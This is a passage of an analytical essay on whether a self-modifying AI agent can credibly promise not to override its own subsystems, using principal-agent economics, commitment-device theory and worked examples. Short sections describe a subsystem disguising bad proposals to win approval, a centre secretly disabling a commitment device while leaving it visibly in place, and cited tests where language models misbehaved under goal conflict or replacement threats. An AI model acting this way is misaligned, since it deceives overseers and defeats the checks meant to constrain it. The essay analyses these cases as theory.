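Intervention does not always discourage a subordinate who has a stake in the outcome. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) opens with Apple's designers under Steve Jobs. Jobs once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one. He rejected much of the designers' work but also noticed flaws they had missed, and they often described his interventions as motivating.

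In Orzach and Quist's model, the agent searches for an idea, and the principal then investigates whether it would be good for each of them. If the investigation reveals nothing, the principal accepts the idea, because both sides expect to benefit on average. If it succeeds, the principal rejects any idea that would be bad for the principal. Let v be the value of an idea to the agent and p the probability that the investigation succeeds. The agent's expected gain from finding an idea is

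(average v) − p × (probability that an idea is bad for the principal) × (average v of such ideas).

More investigation therefore motivates the agent if the ideas the principal would reject are, on average, also bad for the agent. If those ideas are good for the agent, more investigation discourages the agent, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

The subsystem in the worked example gains 4 from every proposal that the centre carries out, including the bad ones, so overrides can only discourage it. Suppose instead that it gained 5 from a good proposal and lost 5 from a bad one, and could not tell them apart. If the centre carried out everything, the subsystem could expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 − 3.5 = −0.5 and would make no proposal. If the centre overrode every bad one, it could expect 0.8 × 5 − 3.5 = +0.5. The centre would then get 4.8 by overriding freely and nothing by promising restraint. How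 closely the interests of the two parts agree therefore matters as much as whether the subsystem can predict the centre. (A subsystem with exactly the same goal as the centre would have no reason to object to a well-judged override.)

In Orzach and Quist's model, handing the decision to the agent can also make the principal investigate less, and never more, because the agent may use the findings against the principal's interests. If the agent was relying on the principal to catch its mistakes, it may then make less effort too.

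In the model, principals sometimes intervene even when this is demotivating. When interests conflict slightly, the principal still prefers to be better informed and accepts some loss of effort, which Orzach and Quist call micromanagement. Holding back is worthwhile only when the conflict is stronger. The Apple example is a single anecdote about an unusual manager, so laboratory and field studies of overruled employees are a better guide to how common each reaction is.

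### How much restraint is enough

The original subsystem, which gains from good and bad proposals alike, does need some restraint from the centre, but it does not need a promise that the centre will carry out everything. Let q be the share of bad proposals that the centre overrides. The subsystem can then expect

4 × (1 − 0.2q) − 3.5 = 0.5 − 0.8q,

which is not negative as long as q is at most 0.625. If the subsystem makes proposals, the centre averages 4.0 + 0.8q.

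| Share of bad proposals overridden | Subsystem's expected result from a proposal | Centre's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.5 | 4.0 |
| 50% | +0.1 | 4.4 |
| 62.5% | 0 | 4.5 |
| 75% | −0.1 | 0 (no proposal) |
| 100% | −0.3 | 0 (no proposal) |

The centre does best by overriding 62.5% of bad proposals, which gives it an average of 4.5. At that rate the subsystem only breaks even by making a proposal, and the calculation assumes that it makes one anyway. If it slightly overestimated how often the centre intervenes, it would stop making proposals and the centre would lose the whole 4.5. A cautious centre would therefore override somewhat less often, since reducing the share to 50% lowers its average by only 0.1.

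If bad proposals differed in how much harm they did, the centre could do better by letting the milder ones through. Suppose half of them did it 2 units of harm and half did it 6, so the average is still 4. It could let through the same 37.5% of bad proposals, all of them milder ones, and average 4.8 − 0.2 × 0.375 × 2 = 4.65. Aghion and Tirole described a similar arrangement, in which the principal loses something by reversing a decision and so does it only when the stakes are high.

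Partial restraint is no easier to make credible than full restraint. Overriding a bad proposal saves the centre 4, whether it has promised to let through every bad proposal or three in every eight. Breaches of the partial promise are also harder to detect. If the centre has promised to carry out everything, a single override proves that it has broken its promise. Under the partial promise, the subsystem should expect the centre to override 12.5% of all its proposals, compared with 20% if the centre overrides every bad one. A subsystem that could observe only how often the centre overrode it would need roughly a hundred proposals to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence.

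## Could the agent give all its parts one goal and need no promise?

The centre in the worked example needs a promise only because the subsystem has a different goal. A centre that can rewrite its subsystems could instead give them its own goal and override them whenever it chose.

### The example with one goal

Suppose the centre gives the subsystem its own goal before the subsystem starts work on a proposal. Instead of gaining 4 when the centre carries out a proposal, the subsystem now values the centre's result, minus the 3.5 it uses up in making the proposal. If the centre overrides every bad proposal, the subsystem can expect 0.8 × 6 − 3.5 = +1.3 from making one, so it does. If the centre carried out everything, the subsystem could expect only 4.0 − 3.5 = +0.5. It therefore prefers that the centre override bad proposals, and a promise not to would make things worse by the subsystem's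 own standard.

| Arrangement | Centre's average result | After subtracting the cost of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Original subsystem; the centre overrides every bad proposal | 0 (no proposal) | 0 |
| Original subsystem; the centre keeps a promise to carry out everything | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Original subsystem; the centre keeps a promise to override only 62.5% of bad proposals | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Rewritten subsystem; the centre overrides every bad proposal | 4.8 | 1.3 |

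In the last column, one unit of the subsystem's cost counts the same as one unit of the centre's result. Whoever writes the new goal has to choose that exchange rate. If the goal left out the cost, the subsystem would spend 10 on a proposal it expected to bring in 4.8.

A shared goal also helps in cases where no promise could. The original subsystem would never make a proposal that cost it more than 4, but the rewritten one will if the cost is below 4.8.

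Kydland and Prescott's formula shows why the time inconsistency disappears, although they did not use it for this purpose. Its second factor is the total effect of people's earlier decision on the government's objective. If those people are already maximising the same objective, a small change in their decision has no effect on it, so the second factor is zero and the government loses nothing by choosing again later.

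### Loyal divisions

The economist Robin Hanson's version of Williamson's puzzle makes this solution look attractive. In *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, he compared a dozen separate public firms with a dozen divisions of one large firm. The divisions collect the same accounting data as the separate firms, their managers have the same incentives, and investors can buy "tracking stocks" that follow a single division. The chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating the divisions and usually leaves them alone. Hanson thought profitability data showed that the largest firms were too big, and wondered why they didn't switch to this arrangement.

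Hanson considered two kinds of answer. Divisions may be unable to reproduce the accounts, outside monitoring and incentives of real firms, or they may be able to, but few chief executives would allow it. He found the second more plausible. A chief executive who leaves the divisions alone has little to do and arguably deserves less pay than the division managers, so chief executives have a reason to look busy.

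Hanson's preferred answer doesn't apply very well to agents, because an agent's centre has no salary to defend. It also doesn't fit the worked example, where the centre would willingly choose restraint in advance.

The idea of divisions whose managers have no interests of their own does carry over. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that copies of one AGI would have the same or nearly the same values, so they could ask each other for information and get honest answers. People with different values often can't do this. A monopolist who knew the most each buyer would pay could charge a penny less and make every worthwhile sale, but buyers who were asked would name a low figure. The monopolist therefore has to set one price for everybody and loses some worthwhile sales. If copies of one AGI ran both the seller and the buyer, the two companies could merge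 and charge each other efficient prices. The transfer prices that Williamson's supplier had good reason to fear would then be harmless, because neither division would care which one recorded the profit.

Dai concluded that a company with fully aligned workers and managers could adopt Hanson's divisions and keep gaining as it grew. A reader of the post pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made much the same argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wrote that an AI's modules, unlike human workers, need not have different preferences from the whole system, so the AI might avoid many of the inefficiencies of large organisations. It would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

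An agent's parts may still have conflicting goals, however. Dai agreed that the argument fails for a collection of specialised AI services, each optimised for its own task, because they would probably have conflicts of interest. Dai took this as a reason to expect a strongly self-modifying agent to improve faster than such a collection. Copying an agent doesn't guarantee a shared goal either. If an agent wants its own score to be high, its copy will want the copy's score to be high, and the two may compete.

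### Parts that agree but know different things

Rohin Shah, replying to Dai, accepted that shared values would remove conflicts of interest but thought that other problems would remain. In Shah's experience, the problem in large companies was that the company's plan, so far as there was one, was too large and complex for an employee to understand easily, not that Shah wanted something different from the company. Even perfectly loyal parts might have to work without understanding the whole plan if explaining it to each of them took too much effort. They might also have different skills. Economists have studied organisations of this kind, and a review by Garicano includes team theory, which studies people who have the same goal but different information.

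These costs make a large agent less efficient, but it still needs no promise. Suppose the rewritten subsystem can tell for certain whether a finished proposal is good, while the centre, which has only glanced at it, is wrong three times in ten. The subsystem will discard the bad proposals itself. The centre then does best by carrying out every proposal it receives, because if it acted on its own impression it would reject 30% of the good ones and lose 6 each time. As long as the centre knows how unreliable its impression is, it is in its interest at the moment of decision not to override the subsystem.

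Shah also suggested that divisions of one firm no longer compete with other firms, so the firm can't learn from seeing which companies succeed. Dai answered that each division could keep separate accounts and the firm could close any that lost money. This works less well if every division is the only supplier of what it makes, which was the case Shah had in mind. Shah guessed that the effect was small and ended up more convinced that conflicts of interest are the larger problem. Dai stayed somewhat unsure, partly because Hanson had remarked that people with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly, and Dai could not find out what other factors Hanson meant.

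### A principal who means well

Crémer's point about benevolent principals looks like a more serious difficulty. His main example, from *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995), is a model in which workers make less effort once the principal can see their ability directly. Some invented numbers show how this can leave the principal worse off. Half of all workers are good and half are poor. Good workers succeed with probability 0.9 if they work hard and 0.5 if they don't. For poor workers, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. Hard work lowers a worker's payoff by 3, and keeping the job for a second and final period raises it by 10. The principal can replace anyone with a new worker of unknown ability.

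At arm's length, the principal sees only successes and failures. Failure suggests a poor worker, so the principal dismisses anyone who fails. Hard work raises a good worker's chance of staying by 0.4, which is worth 4 to the worker and exceeds the cost of 3. For a poor worker, hard work is worth only 2. If the principal can observe ability directly, it will keep good workers even if they fail and dismiss poor ones even if they succeed, so nobody has a reason to work hard. Over the two periods, the expected number of successes per job falls from 0.88 to 0.70. Slightly better selection of workers adds 0.02, but the loss of effort subtracts 0.20.

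The principal would like to threaten to dismiss every worker who fails. But once a worker has failed and the principal knows that worker is good, both would prefer to drop the threat. As Crémer stressed, the principal is not misusing its authority here.

However, the model depends on workers having careers, because they make an effort to keep jobs they value for their own reasons. A subsystem with the centre's goal makes an effort because it expects the proposal to bring in 4.8 and use up 3.5, and it would do so even if the centre planned to delete it the next day. Rewriting the subordinate's goal removes the problem, but making the principal benevolent does not, because that changes only what the principal wants.

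Crémer's other example has the same limit. If a state-owned firm that aims at the general good cannot commit in advance to how much it will produce, it can make a market work worse than it would with only private firms. Crémer blamed the lack of commitment rather than misaligned incentives, but the example seems to need both, because the state-owned firm's private competitors still pursue profit.

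His model remains relevant to subsystems that keep goals of their own. If a centre gave more memory to the subsystems it rated highly, they would have something like careers, and a centre able to inspect them closely would resemble the informed principal. Poor information can be just as harmful. In Zhu's *Better Monitoring . . .Worse Productivity?* (2018), the principal observes an agent's work privately and may dismiss the agent after a bad signal. Suppose effort lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and a bad signal appears with probability 0.11 if the agent shirks and 0.01 if it works. A punishment of 10 is enough to motivate the agent, and an agent that works loses only 0.1 on average from punishment. With a noisier signal, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, a punishment of 5 is enough, but the working agent loses 2.5 on average.

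Once the contract is in force, Zhu's principal cannot refrain from acting on every bad signal, even a weak one, because doing so gives the agent the strongest incentive that day. Both sides foresee that this will be too harsh, so they agree on a milder punishment at the outset. Adding enough noisy information to a monitoring system that worked well can reduce the agent's effort to zero. Crémer (2010), in *Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard*, found that an agent can also have more reason to reveal what it knows when the principal has less information. A shared goal would avoid all these effects because the centre would not have to reward or punish the subsystem.

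### Brains with conflicting parts

A shared goal solves many problems, but evolution need not produce brains whose parts all pursue one goal. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) proved that the best decision-making system for a single purpose, given natural physiological limits, can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. Conflict inside a collective can therefore arise even if natural selection acts only on the collective.

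An animal that has to find food and avoid predators roughly illustrates how this might happen. A small circuit may be unable to weigh every consideration that bears on survival. Two small circuits, one that always drives the animal toward food and one that always drives it toward safety, might together do better than two that each attempt the whole calculation poorly. The theorem shows only that an optimal system can look like this, not how often one would. Still, giving every part the whole goal may be a mistake when the parts are too limited to use it.

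Errors are another reason to keep parts separate. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) compares two designs with three modules each. In the unitary design, every module connects directly to every other. In the modular design, two advisers make separate recommendations, and a third module carries out whichever is closer to the action it would have chosen itself. Random mutations then damage or repair the modules, and damage is at least as likely as repair.

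Every mutation affects behaviour in the unitary design, but in the modular design the number of mutations that affect behaviour is at most the number in the module with the most mutations. If one adviser has two mutations, the other has one and the third module has none, for example, all three affect behaviour in the unitary design and at most two do in the modular design. Bisin and Iantchev proved that a population with the modular design grows faster in the long run if the environment is stable, even though many of its members contain advisers that disagree.

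If the environment fluctuates, the unitary design may respond more precisely, and the modular design does better only if it is precise enough. Disagreement among modules then becomes useful in itself, because modules that all hold the same correct model will all be wrong after a change that none of them detects. However, much of this benefit comes from spreading risk across a population, so a single agent would not necessarily get it.

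In *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, Brocas and Carrillo (2008) assume conflict between the brain's systems instead of deriving it. Drawing on evidence from neuroscience, they model the brain as an organisation of two systems that differ in what they know, how far ahead they look and how strongly temptations affect them. When the systems differ in information and time horizon, the uninformed one does best by tying consumption to labour in every period. In an earlier working paper with the same title, the rule is that consuming more today requires working more today. Presumably this discourages the informed system from exaggerating its needs, because it has to work more whenever it claims more. When the systems differ in information and temptation, the best rule is a cap on consumption.

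Both rules give the informed system limited freedom, much as partial restraint does in the worked example. But if the system that sets a rule could rewrite it after seeing how the other responds, it would have the same problem as the centre.

### Merging goals and training them in

Instead of imposing its own goal, the centre might merge the goals of its parts into a single utility function. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, a group that maximises expected utility on behalf of members who do the same must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Such a sum can be inflexible. Suppose two subsystems share ten hours of computing time and each values every hour equally. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the merged agent gives all ten hours to the first subsystem. If the weights are equal, it has no preference between an even split and giving all ten hours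 to either subsystem.

The merged agent can never prefer a coin toss for the ten hours to both possible outcomes, however fair the toss might seem, because it values the toss at the average of the two. Whichever subsystem lost would also have a reason to go back on the deal. Before the merger, each subsystem could gain by overstating how much it valued an hour, unless the centre could read its real values directly.

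The parts could instead agree on a procedure that gives them no reason to lie. One subsystem could divide the time and the other choose a share, or each could control its own type of decision. This handles unforeseen situations better, but the parts keep their separate goals, and a centre that can overturn the procedure has to promise not to. Imposing the centre's goal avoids the bargaining but ignores the parts' own goals.

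It also assumes that the centre can write a goal into a subsystem accurately, which is a strong assumption for subsystems built on large language models, because they acquire their behaviour through training. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, considered systems in which a supervising AI agent assigns subtasks to others and combines their answers. The supervisor does not automatically see what the others have read, cannot easily interpret their parameters, and may not see their reasoning. Rauba and colleagues held, as Dai did, that such gaps do no harm if all the agents have the same goal and report truthfully. But they argued that language models can develop goals nobody gave them, citing simulated tests in which models misbehaved when they faced a conflict of goals or a threat of replacement. These tests make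 it unsafe to assume that every part will pursue the goal it was given, though they don't show how often real systems of this kind contain parts that won't.

Rauba and colleagues recommended tools from economics that change the parts' incentives. In their example, an employer cannot see whether a gold miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and otherwise the find is worth $500. A bonus of $100 for a large find motivates the miner and raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. But after a large find, the employer would be $100 better off not paying. A court can enforce the miner's contract, but a centre that controls its subsystems' rewards would have to make its own promise of a bonus credible. This remedy therefore still needs the kind of promise that a shared goal was supposed to make unnecessary.

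### What the rewrite costs

Even an accurate rewrite has to define the subsystem's goal by the centre's real result, not by the centre's opinion of a proposal. Suppose the subsystem can again spend 1 to make a bad proposal look good, and its new goal values every proposal that looks good at 6. It can then expect 6 − 3.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.3 if it disguises the bad proposals and 1.3 if it is honest. The real result of disguising them, after all costs, is only 0.3. A goal defined by the centre's verdicts would therefore lead the subsystem to spend effort on persuasion again.

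Subsystems may also learn slowly from a goal that covers the whole agent. Suppose a hundred subsystems like the rewritten one each learn by trial and error. A subsystem scored only on its own proposals needs about 14 trials to tell with reasonable confidence that making a proposal is better than doing nothing. If it is scored on the total for all hundred, it needs about 2,700 trials of each option, because the others' good and bad luck obscures its own contribution. The narrower score solves this problem but gives the subsystem a reason to ignore its effects on the others. Subsystems that can work out the consequences of their actions without trial and error would not have this problem.

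Dai saw a similar trade-off for whole brain emulations, which are software copies of human brains. Assigning every task to the emulation that does it best would produce a workforce with many different values. Dai expected that copies of an AGI could specialise and probably still share their values. This may be right if each copy is capable enough to understand the whole goal.

The rewrite can also deprive the agent of independent judgement. If the centre fails to recognise half of the bad proposals, it averages 4.4 instead of 4.8. A second subsystem that checked proposals in the same way would miss the same ones, so the average would stay at 4.4. A checker that used a different method and caught half of the missed proposals would raise the average to 4.6, before subtracting the resources used for checking. This checker can share the centre's goal, because it only needs different evidence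 or a different way of reasoning. The centre loses this benefit only if the rewrite copies the centre's methods as well as its goal.

A mistake in the goal itself is harder to catch. If the designers specified the centre's goal badly, every subsystem that shares the goal will approve the same harmful plans, however carefully it checks them. Only a part that values something else has a reason to object. But the centre, judging by its own goal, will see the objection as an error and expect a net gain from overriding it. An agent that keeps such a part for its objections therefore still needs a credible promise not to override it.

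## Can an agent that can undo any rule bind itself with one?

An agent that wanted to protect a dissenting part could write a rule into its own code forbidding the centre to override that part, but the centre could delete the rule. Philosophers have long argued about whether a rule can bind someone who is able to cancel it. They were writing about sovereigns, parliaments and people who make promises to themselves, so applying their arguments to self-modifying agents is an inference.

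### Bound only to oneself

In Part II of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) argued that a sovereign is not subject to the law. A sovereign who finds a law troublesome can repeal it, and Hobbes thought that anyone who can be free at will is free already. He concluded more generally that a person bound only to himself is not bound, because whoever can bind can also release.

Kant raised the same difficulty for moral duties, and in 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer turned it into an argument that nobody has duties to themselves. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), sets out its three premises. First, anyone who is owed a duty has a right against the person who owes it. Second, anyone with such a right can give it up, which releases the person who owes the duty. Third, nobody can release themselves from an obligation. If people owed duties to themselves, the first two premises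 would let them release themselves, which the third rules out.

Muñoz rejected the third premise, using a reply to Hobbes by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. A sovereign who can repeal a law is still under it until the repeal, just as a student who can drop a course still has to attend until the form is signed. Hobbes's principle also fails as a piece of logic. It can be written as

◊◊p → ◊p,

where ◊ means "it is permissible that". Suppose the law bans birthday cakes but lets anyone petition for an exemption. Petitioning is permissible, and baking is permissible for somebody who has the exemption. It doesn't follow that baking is permissible for somebody who never petitioned.

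This preserves the obligation but does little to restrain anyone. As Muñoz conceded, the sovereign never has to give up anything he wants to obey the law. If he wants free sandwiches, he can decree that sovereigns eat for free. Muñoz held that a reason against an act must still apply even if the agent decides to do it. A duty that the decision itself cancels fails this test, so it gives no reason to comply.

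The centre's promise looks stronger than this because normally only the subsystem it was made to could release the centre, but a centre that can rewrite the subsystem can make it agree. Muñoz gives a very similar example. You have promised a friend a lift from the airport, and you know the friend would gladly let you off if you asked. You still owe the lift, but as long as asking is easy and painless, the promise gives you no reason to drive to the airport.

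Some philosophers think that releasing oneself is harder than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* describes Kanygina's proposal that a weak-willed or negligent decision does not count as a release. A diabetic who talks herself into eating cake may therefore still have wronged herself. Even if that is right, the duty did not stop her from eating it. Similarly, the subsystem in the worked example needs to predict whether the centre will discard its plan, and an override that the centre had no right to make would harm it just as much as a legitimate one.

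A credible commitment therefore requires only that the agent be predictably restrained, not that it be obliged. A centre that had promised nothing but had no means of overriding the subsystem would be credible. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, points out that people can also credibly present themselves as committed when they are not. Pretending would not help the centre in the worked example, because the subsystem knows the centre's payoffs and can work out what it will do.

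### Amending the amendment rule

The centre might add a second rule that forbids it to delete the first. Legal philosophers have studied a similar arrangement in constitutions, which contain rules for changing their other rules. In *The Dilemma*, Suber asked how anyone could lawfully change these amendment rules. Either they apply to themselves, or changing them requires a higher set of rules, which requires a still higher set, and so on without end. An agent with finite memory cannot store an endless series of rules, so its highest rule must either govern its own deletion or be unprotected.

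The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought that a rule could not authorise its own replacement. Suppose a constitution makes an amendment valid if and only if two-thirds of legislators vote for it, and they use this clause to replace it with one that requires three quarters. The new clause gets its validity from the old one but contradicts it, since an amendment with 70% support is valid under the old clause and invalid under the new one. Suber, in *Self-Application*, treats this as a real paradox for anyone who sees legal change as a logical deduction, but he observes that accepted legal procedures often produce results inconsistent with the authority they started from. A program that overwrites itself raises even less of a problem, because the old version runs and is replaced by the new one without any deduction.

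The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two ways a parliament can be all-powerful. If its power is "continuing", every later parliament has the same power, so none can pass a law that its successors cannot repeal. A parliament with "self-embracing" power can limit itself permanently. In *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber compared continuing power to John Stuart Mill's view that freedom does not include being allowed to give it away.

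An agent with a continuing power to rewrite itself cannot bind itself with a rule, however many other rules protect that rule. An agent with a self-embracing power could bind itself, for example by destroying its only means of editing some part of itself. Which power an agent has depends on how it is built, including any internal boundaries its designers added. Hart's distinction between these two powers leaves out a middle case, which includes most precommitment devices, where the agent can give up a power and later recover it with some difficulty or loss.

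### Ways to tie one's hands

The economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Jon Elster both studied how people restrain themselves without relying on a sense of duty. Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining was mainly about tactics by which one side gains an advantage by credibly tying its own hands. Elster was more interested in weakness of will. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, examines the five conditions that Elster set in 1979 for an act to count as binding oneself:

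- The person does it in order to make a later decision more likely.
- It does not leave all the old options open.
- It sets up some causal process in the outside world.
- It is easier to do than the later act would have been without it.
- It is something the person does, not something the person merely fails to do.

A smoker who deliberately goes for a long walk in the mountains without cigarettes meets these conditions, but one who forgets the packet at home does not. The third condition rules out simply deciding to be strong, because people who need a commitment device have good reason to distrust such decisions.

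Elster's smoker can remove the option of smoking, as on the mountain walk, or make it less appealing by telling friends, who will be sarcastic about any lapse. Similarly, the centre could delete the routine it uses for overrides, or arrange to lose computing time whenever it overrides. Neither would help much if the centre could easily write the routine again or cancel the arrangement.

Elster also listed changes to one's own preferences. The centre could give itself an aversion to overriding the subsystem, like the aversion to breaking promises that Miller and colleagues imagined. This has an advantage over an ordinary rule because a centre that foresees the effects of modifying itself will judge whether to remove the aversion by its current goal, which includes the aversion, and so will not want to remove it. But the aversion has to cover rewriting the subsystem as well as reversing its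 decisions.

The centre could also enlist somebody else, as Odysseus did with his crew. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubted that this always fits Elster's third condition. If a drinker gives the car keys to a friend, and at midnight a child falls ill and needs a doctor, what happens depends on the friend's judgement. Rothwell replied that losing control of the later decision is the purpose of the arrangement. But good judgement in an outsider who shared the centre's goal would make the arrangement useless to the centre. If that outsider held the key to the override routine and released it whenever that did more good than harm, the outsider would release it for every bad proposal. The subsystem would again expect to lose 0.3 and would propose nothing. The keyholder has to be rigid or want something different from what the centre wants.

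Another of Elster's methods is to avoid certain information. Suppose the centre does not look at proposals before carrying them out. An unexamined proposal is worth 4.0 on average, so the centre will carry it out without further restraint. It might be tempted to look, but it would have to decide before knowing whether the proposal was bad. Looking would avoid a loss of 4 with probability 0.2, an average gain of 0.8. If an inspection uses resources worth more than 0.8, the centre will choose not to look, and the subsystem can rely on that. But a centre that can read its subsystems directly may be able to inspect a proposal using almost no resources.

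### Hostages

Schelling also mentioned in a footnote that exchanging hostages once gave people an incentive to keep promises. Williamson thought that modern businesses do something equivalent, and built a simple model of it. In his model, a supplier has to buy specialised equipment before a customer confirms an order. Suppose the equipment costs 10 and has no other use, and making the product costs another 20. At delivery, the product will be worth between 0 and 100 to the customer, with every value equally likely.

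If the customer can cancel for free, it will cancel whenever the product is worth less than the price. The supplier has to recover the 10 from the orders that go through, so by Williamson's formulas it must charge about 35.5 to break even. If the customer instead hands over a hostage worth 10, which the supplier keeps if the customer cancels, the price falls to 30. The customer then cancels only if the product is worth less than 20, which is when it is not worth making. Because the supplier charges less, the customer's average gain rises from 20.8 to 22, even though it sometimes loses the hostage.

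One risk of giving a hostage is that a supplier who would like to keep it might provoke a cancellation. Williamson remarked that a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage should send the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. This works if the hostage only has to show that the king can be trusted, but if it also has to make up for the captor's losses, the captor has to value it too.

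The centre could use a hostage either to prevent overrides or to compensate the subsystem for them. To prevent overrides, the centre would have to lose at least 4 from each one, whether or not the subsystem gained anything. A smaller hostage would be enough to compensate the subsystem. Suppose each override transfers 2 from the centre to the subsystem. The subsystem can then expect 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 − 3.5 = +0.1, so it makes proposals. The centre overrides the bad ones and averages 4.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 4.4, which is more than the 4.0 it would get by never overriding.

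Compensation would fail if the subsystem could produce a worthless plan for less than 2, because it could then submit such plans just to collect the payment. A more basic problem is that Williamson's supplier is a separate firm that owns whatever it receives, whereas the centre may be able to take back anything it gives a subsystem. In this example, the compensation is credible only if the centre would lose at least 2 by taking it back.

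### When the device is within reach

Elster originally thought that whole societies might bind themselves, and in 1979 he suggested that periodic elections could be an electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness. By 2000 he considered this a mistake. Constitutions often bind people other than those who wrote them. They may also bind no one, because hardly anything outside a society could hold it to its constitution, whereas a person can hand over control to someone else. Elster allowed a partial exception for bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, but even these can only make the consequences of a breach worse.

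Elster's first doubt is less serious for the centre, because its later self has the same goal and would have agreed to the device beforehand. The second applies to any device stored inside the agent. James Madison called written limits on power "parchment barriers", and a rule in memory that the centre can edit is no stronger. But unlike a whole society, an agent usually has people, other agents and equipment outside it that it does not control.

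Economists have had a similar argument about central banks. Governments are tempted to create more inflation than people expect, because this temporarily raises output. People learn to expect it, so the country ends up with the inflation and without the extra output. One popular remedy is to delegate monetary policy to a central banker who has different incentives. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that if the lack of a way to precommit is a problem for the government, it is equally a problem for the government and the central bank taken together. The government can go back on the delegation, so the remedy only relocates the problem. (McCallum also denied that a central bank without such a device must give in to temptation.)

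The same objection applies to a centre that appoints one of its subsystems as a guardian to decide when overrides are allowed. If the centre can rewrite the guardian as easily as it can rewrite the protected subsystem, the guardian adds no protection.

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, examined what happens if the government can change the arrangement but has to pay for doing so. Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation: Do We Really Need Prohibitive Reappointment Costs?*, restates the model. Output y, measured from its natural level, equals α(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. The government wants to minimise

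π² + λ(y − ȳ)² + φ(f − fᵃ)².

The first term is the government's dislike of inflation. In the second, ȳ is an output target above the natural level, and λ is how much the government cares about reaching it. In the third, fᵃ is the penalty for inflation that the government announces for the central banker, and f is the penalty it actually imposes. The third term is therefore the government's loss from changing the arrangement, and φ determines the size of that loss.

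The government first announces fᵃ. People then form their expectations and set wages, after which the government chooses f and the central banker sets inflation. A penalty of λαȳ would bring inflation down to zero. But once wages are set, the government does best by choosing

f = fᵃ × φΛ/(1 + φΛ), where Λ = 1 + λα².

The government imposes a smaller penalty than it announced, however large φ is. People foresee the reduction, and inflation is λαȳ/(1 + φΛ²), compared with λαȳ without delegation. Suppose λ and α are both 1 and ȳ is 5. Without delegation, inflation is 5%. If φ is 1, the government announces a penalty of 6 but imposes only 4, and inflation is 1%. If φ is 10, inflation is about 0.12%, and it reaches zero only if φ is infinite.

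Jensen's result depends on the shape of the cost, so it doesn't show that every device with a finite cost must fall short. Because the cost rises with the square of the change, a very small reduction in the penalty costs almost nothing, and the government always gains by making one. If any change at all cost a fixed amount, a government that had announced the right penalty would keep it as long as that amount was at least 12.5, the gain from scrapping the penalty. Rotondi mentions fixed costs as another way to model the problem.

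A finite penalty can be enough to prevent an override in the worked example because the override is all or nothing. It may not be enough to prevent gradual rewriting. A centre that could make small adjustments to a subsystem's judgement, each with a negligible penalty, would be in the position of Jensen's government.

Jensen found that such a penalty can even do harm if the government also relies on its reputation. Without delegation, a government in the same numerical example that breaks its word gains 12.5 at once and loses 25 in the next period, when people expect inflation again. With delegation and φ equal to 1, the gain falls to about 4.2, but the loss falls to 5, because the penalty keeps inflation fairly low even when nobody trusts the government. So the government keeps its word only if it values the next period at least 83% as much as the present one, compared with 50% without delegation.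 Rotondi replied that if the central banker has a separate reputation to protect, a high but finite penalty can make the delegation credible.

Other economists argued that delegation can work if the public can observe its terms. Jensen answered that this assumes no one changes the terms secretly, and Obstfeld and Rogoff noted that a government could secretly compensate its central banker for the penalty. A subsystem that cannot read the centre's code would face the same problem, since the centre could disconnect a device while leaving it visibly in place.

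Persson and Tabellini, whom Rotondi quotes, point out that an institution only needs to be hard to change for as long as existing contracts last. In the worked example, the device has to hold only from the moment the subsystem spends its 3.5 until the centre carries out the plan. A delay could therefore work as well as a penalty. If disabling the device took an hour and the centre had to act on a proposal within a minute, the device would hold for long enough, even if the centre could easily disable it afterwards.

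### Working out the undo cost

In a single round of the worked example, a device stops the centre from overriding bad proposals only if its undo cost, the least the centre can lose by escaping it, is at least 4. If the undo cost is 3, the centre will escape, losing 3 instead of 4. The subsystem foresees this and makes no proposal, so the centre gets 0, as it would without a device. If the undo cost is 5, the centre will carry out a bad proposal and average 4.0 over good and bad proposals together. (At exactly 4 the centre has no preference, and we can assume that it carries out the proposal.) Before the round starts, setting up a device that holds is worth up to 4.0 to the centre.

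The route with the smallest loss is easy to overlook. Suppose the centre arranges to lose 10 whenever it overrides a proposal, and that an outsider can cancel the arrangement. The figures in this table are invented.

| Way to escape a bad proposal | Cost to the centre | Net gain compared with carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Override it and accept the penalty | 10 | −6 |
| Persuade the outsider to cancel the penalty | 5 | −1 |
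| Rewrite the part that imposes the penalty | 1 | +3 |
| Rewrite the subsystem so that it withdraws the proposal | 0.5 | +3.5 |

The undo cost here is 0.5, so the device fails, and raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 would make no difference. The centre would have to raise the cost of the last two routes. For example, it could have the part that imposes the penalty also do essential work, so that rewriting that part would put the work at risk.

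A single escape may also cover several proposals. If three bad proposals arrive together and the centre can remove the device for all of them at once, it saves 12, so the undo cost must be at least 12.

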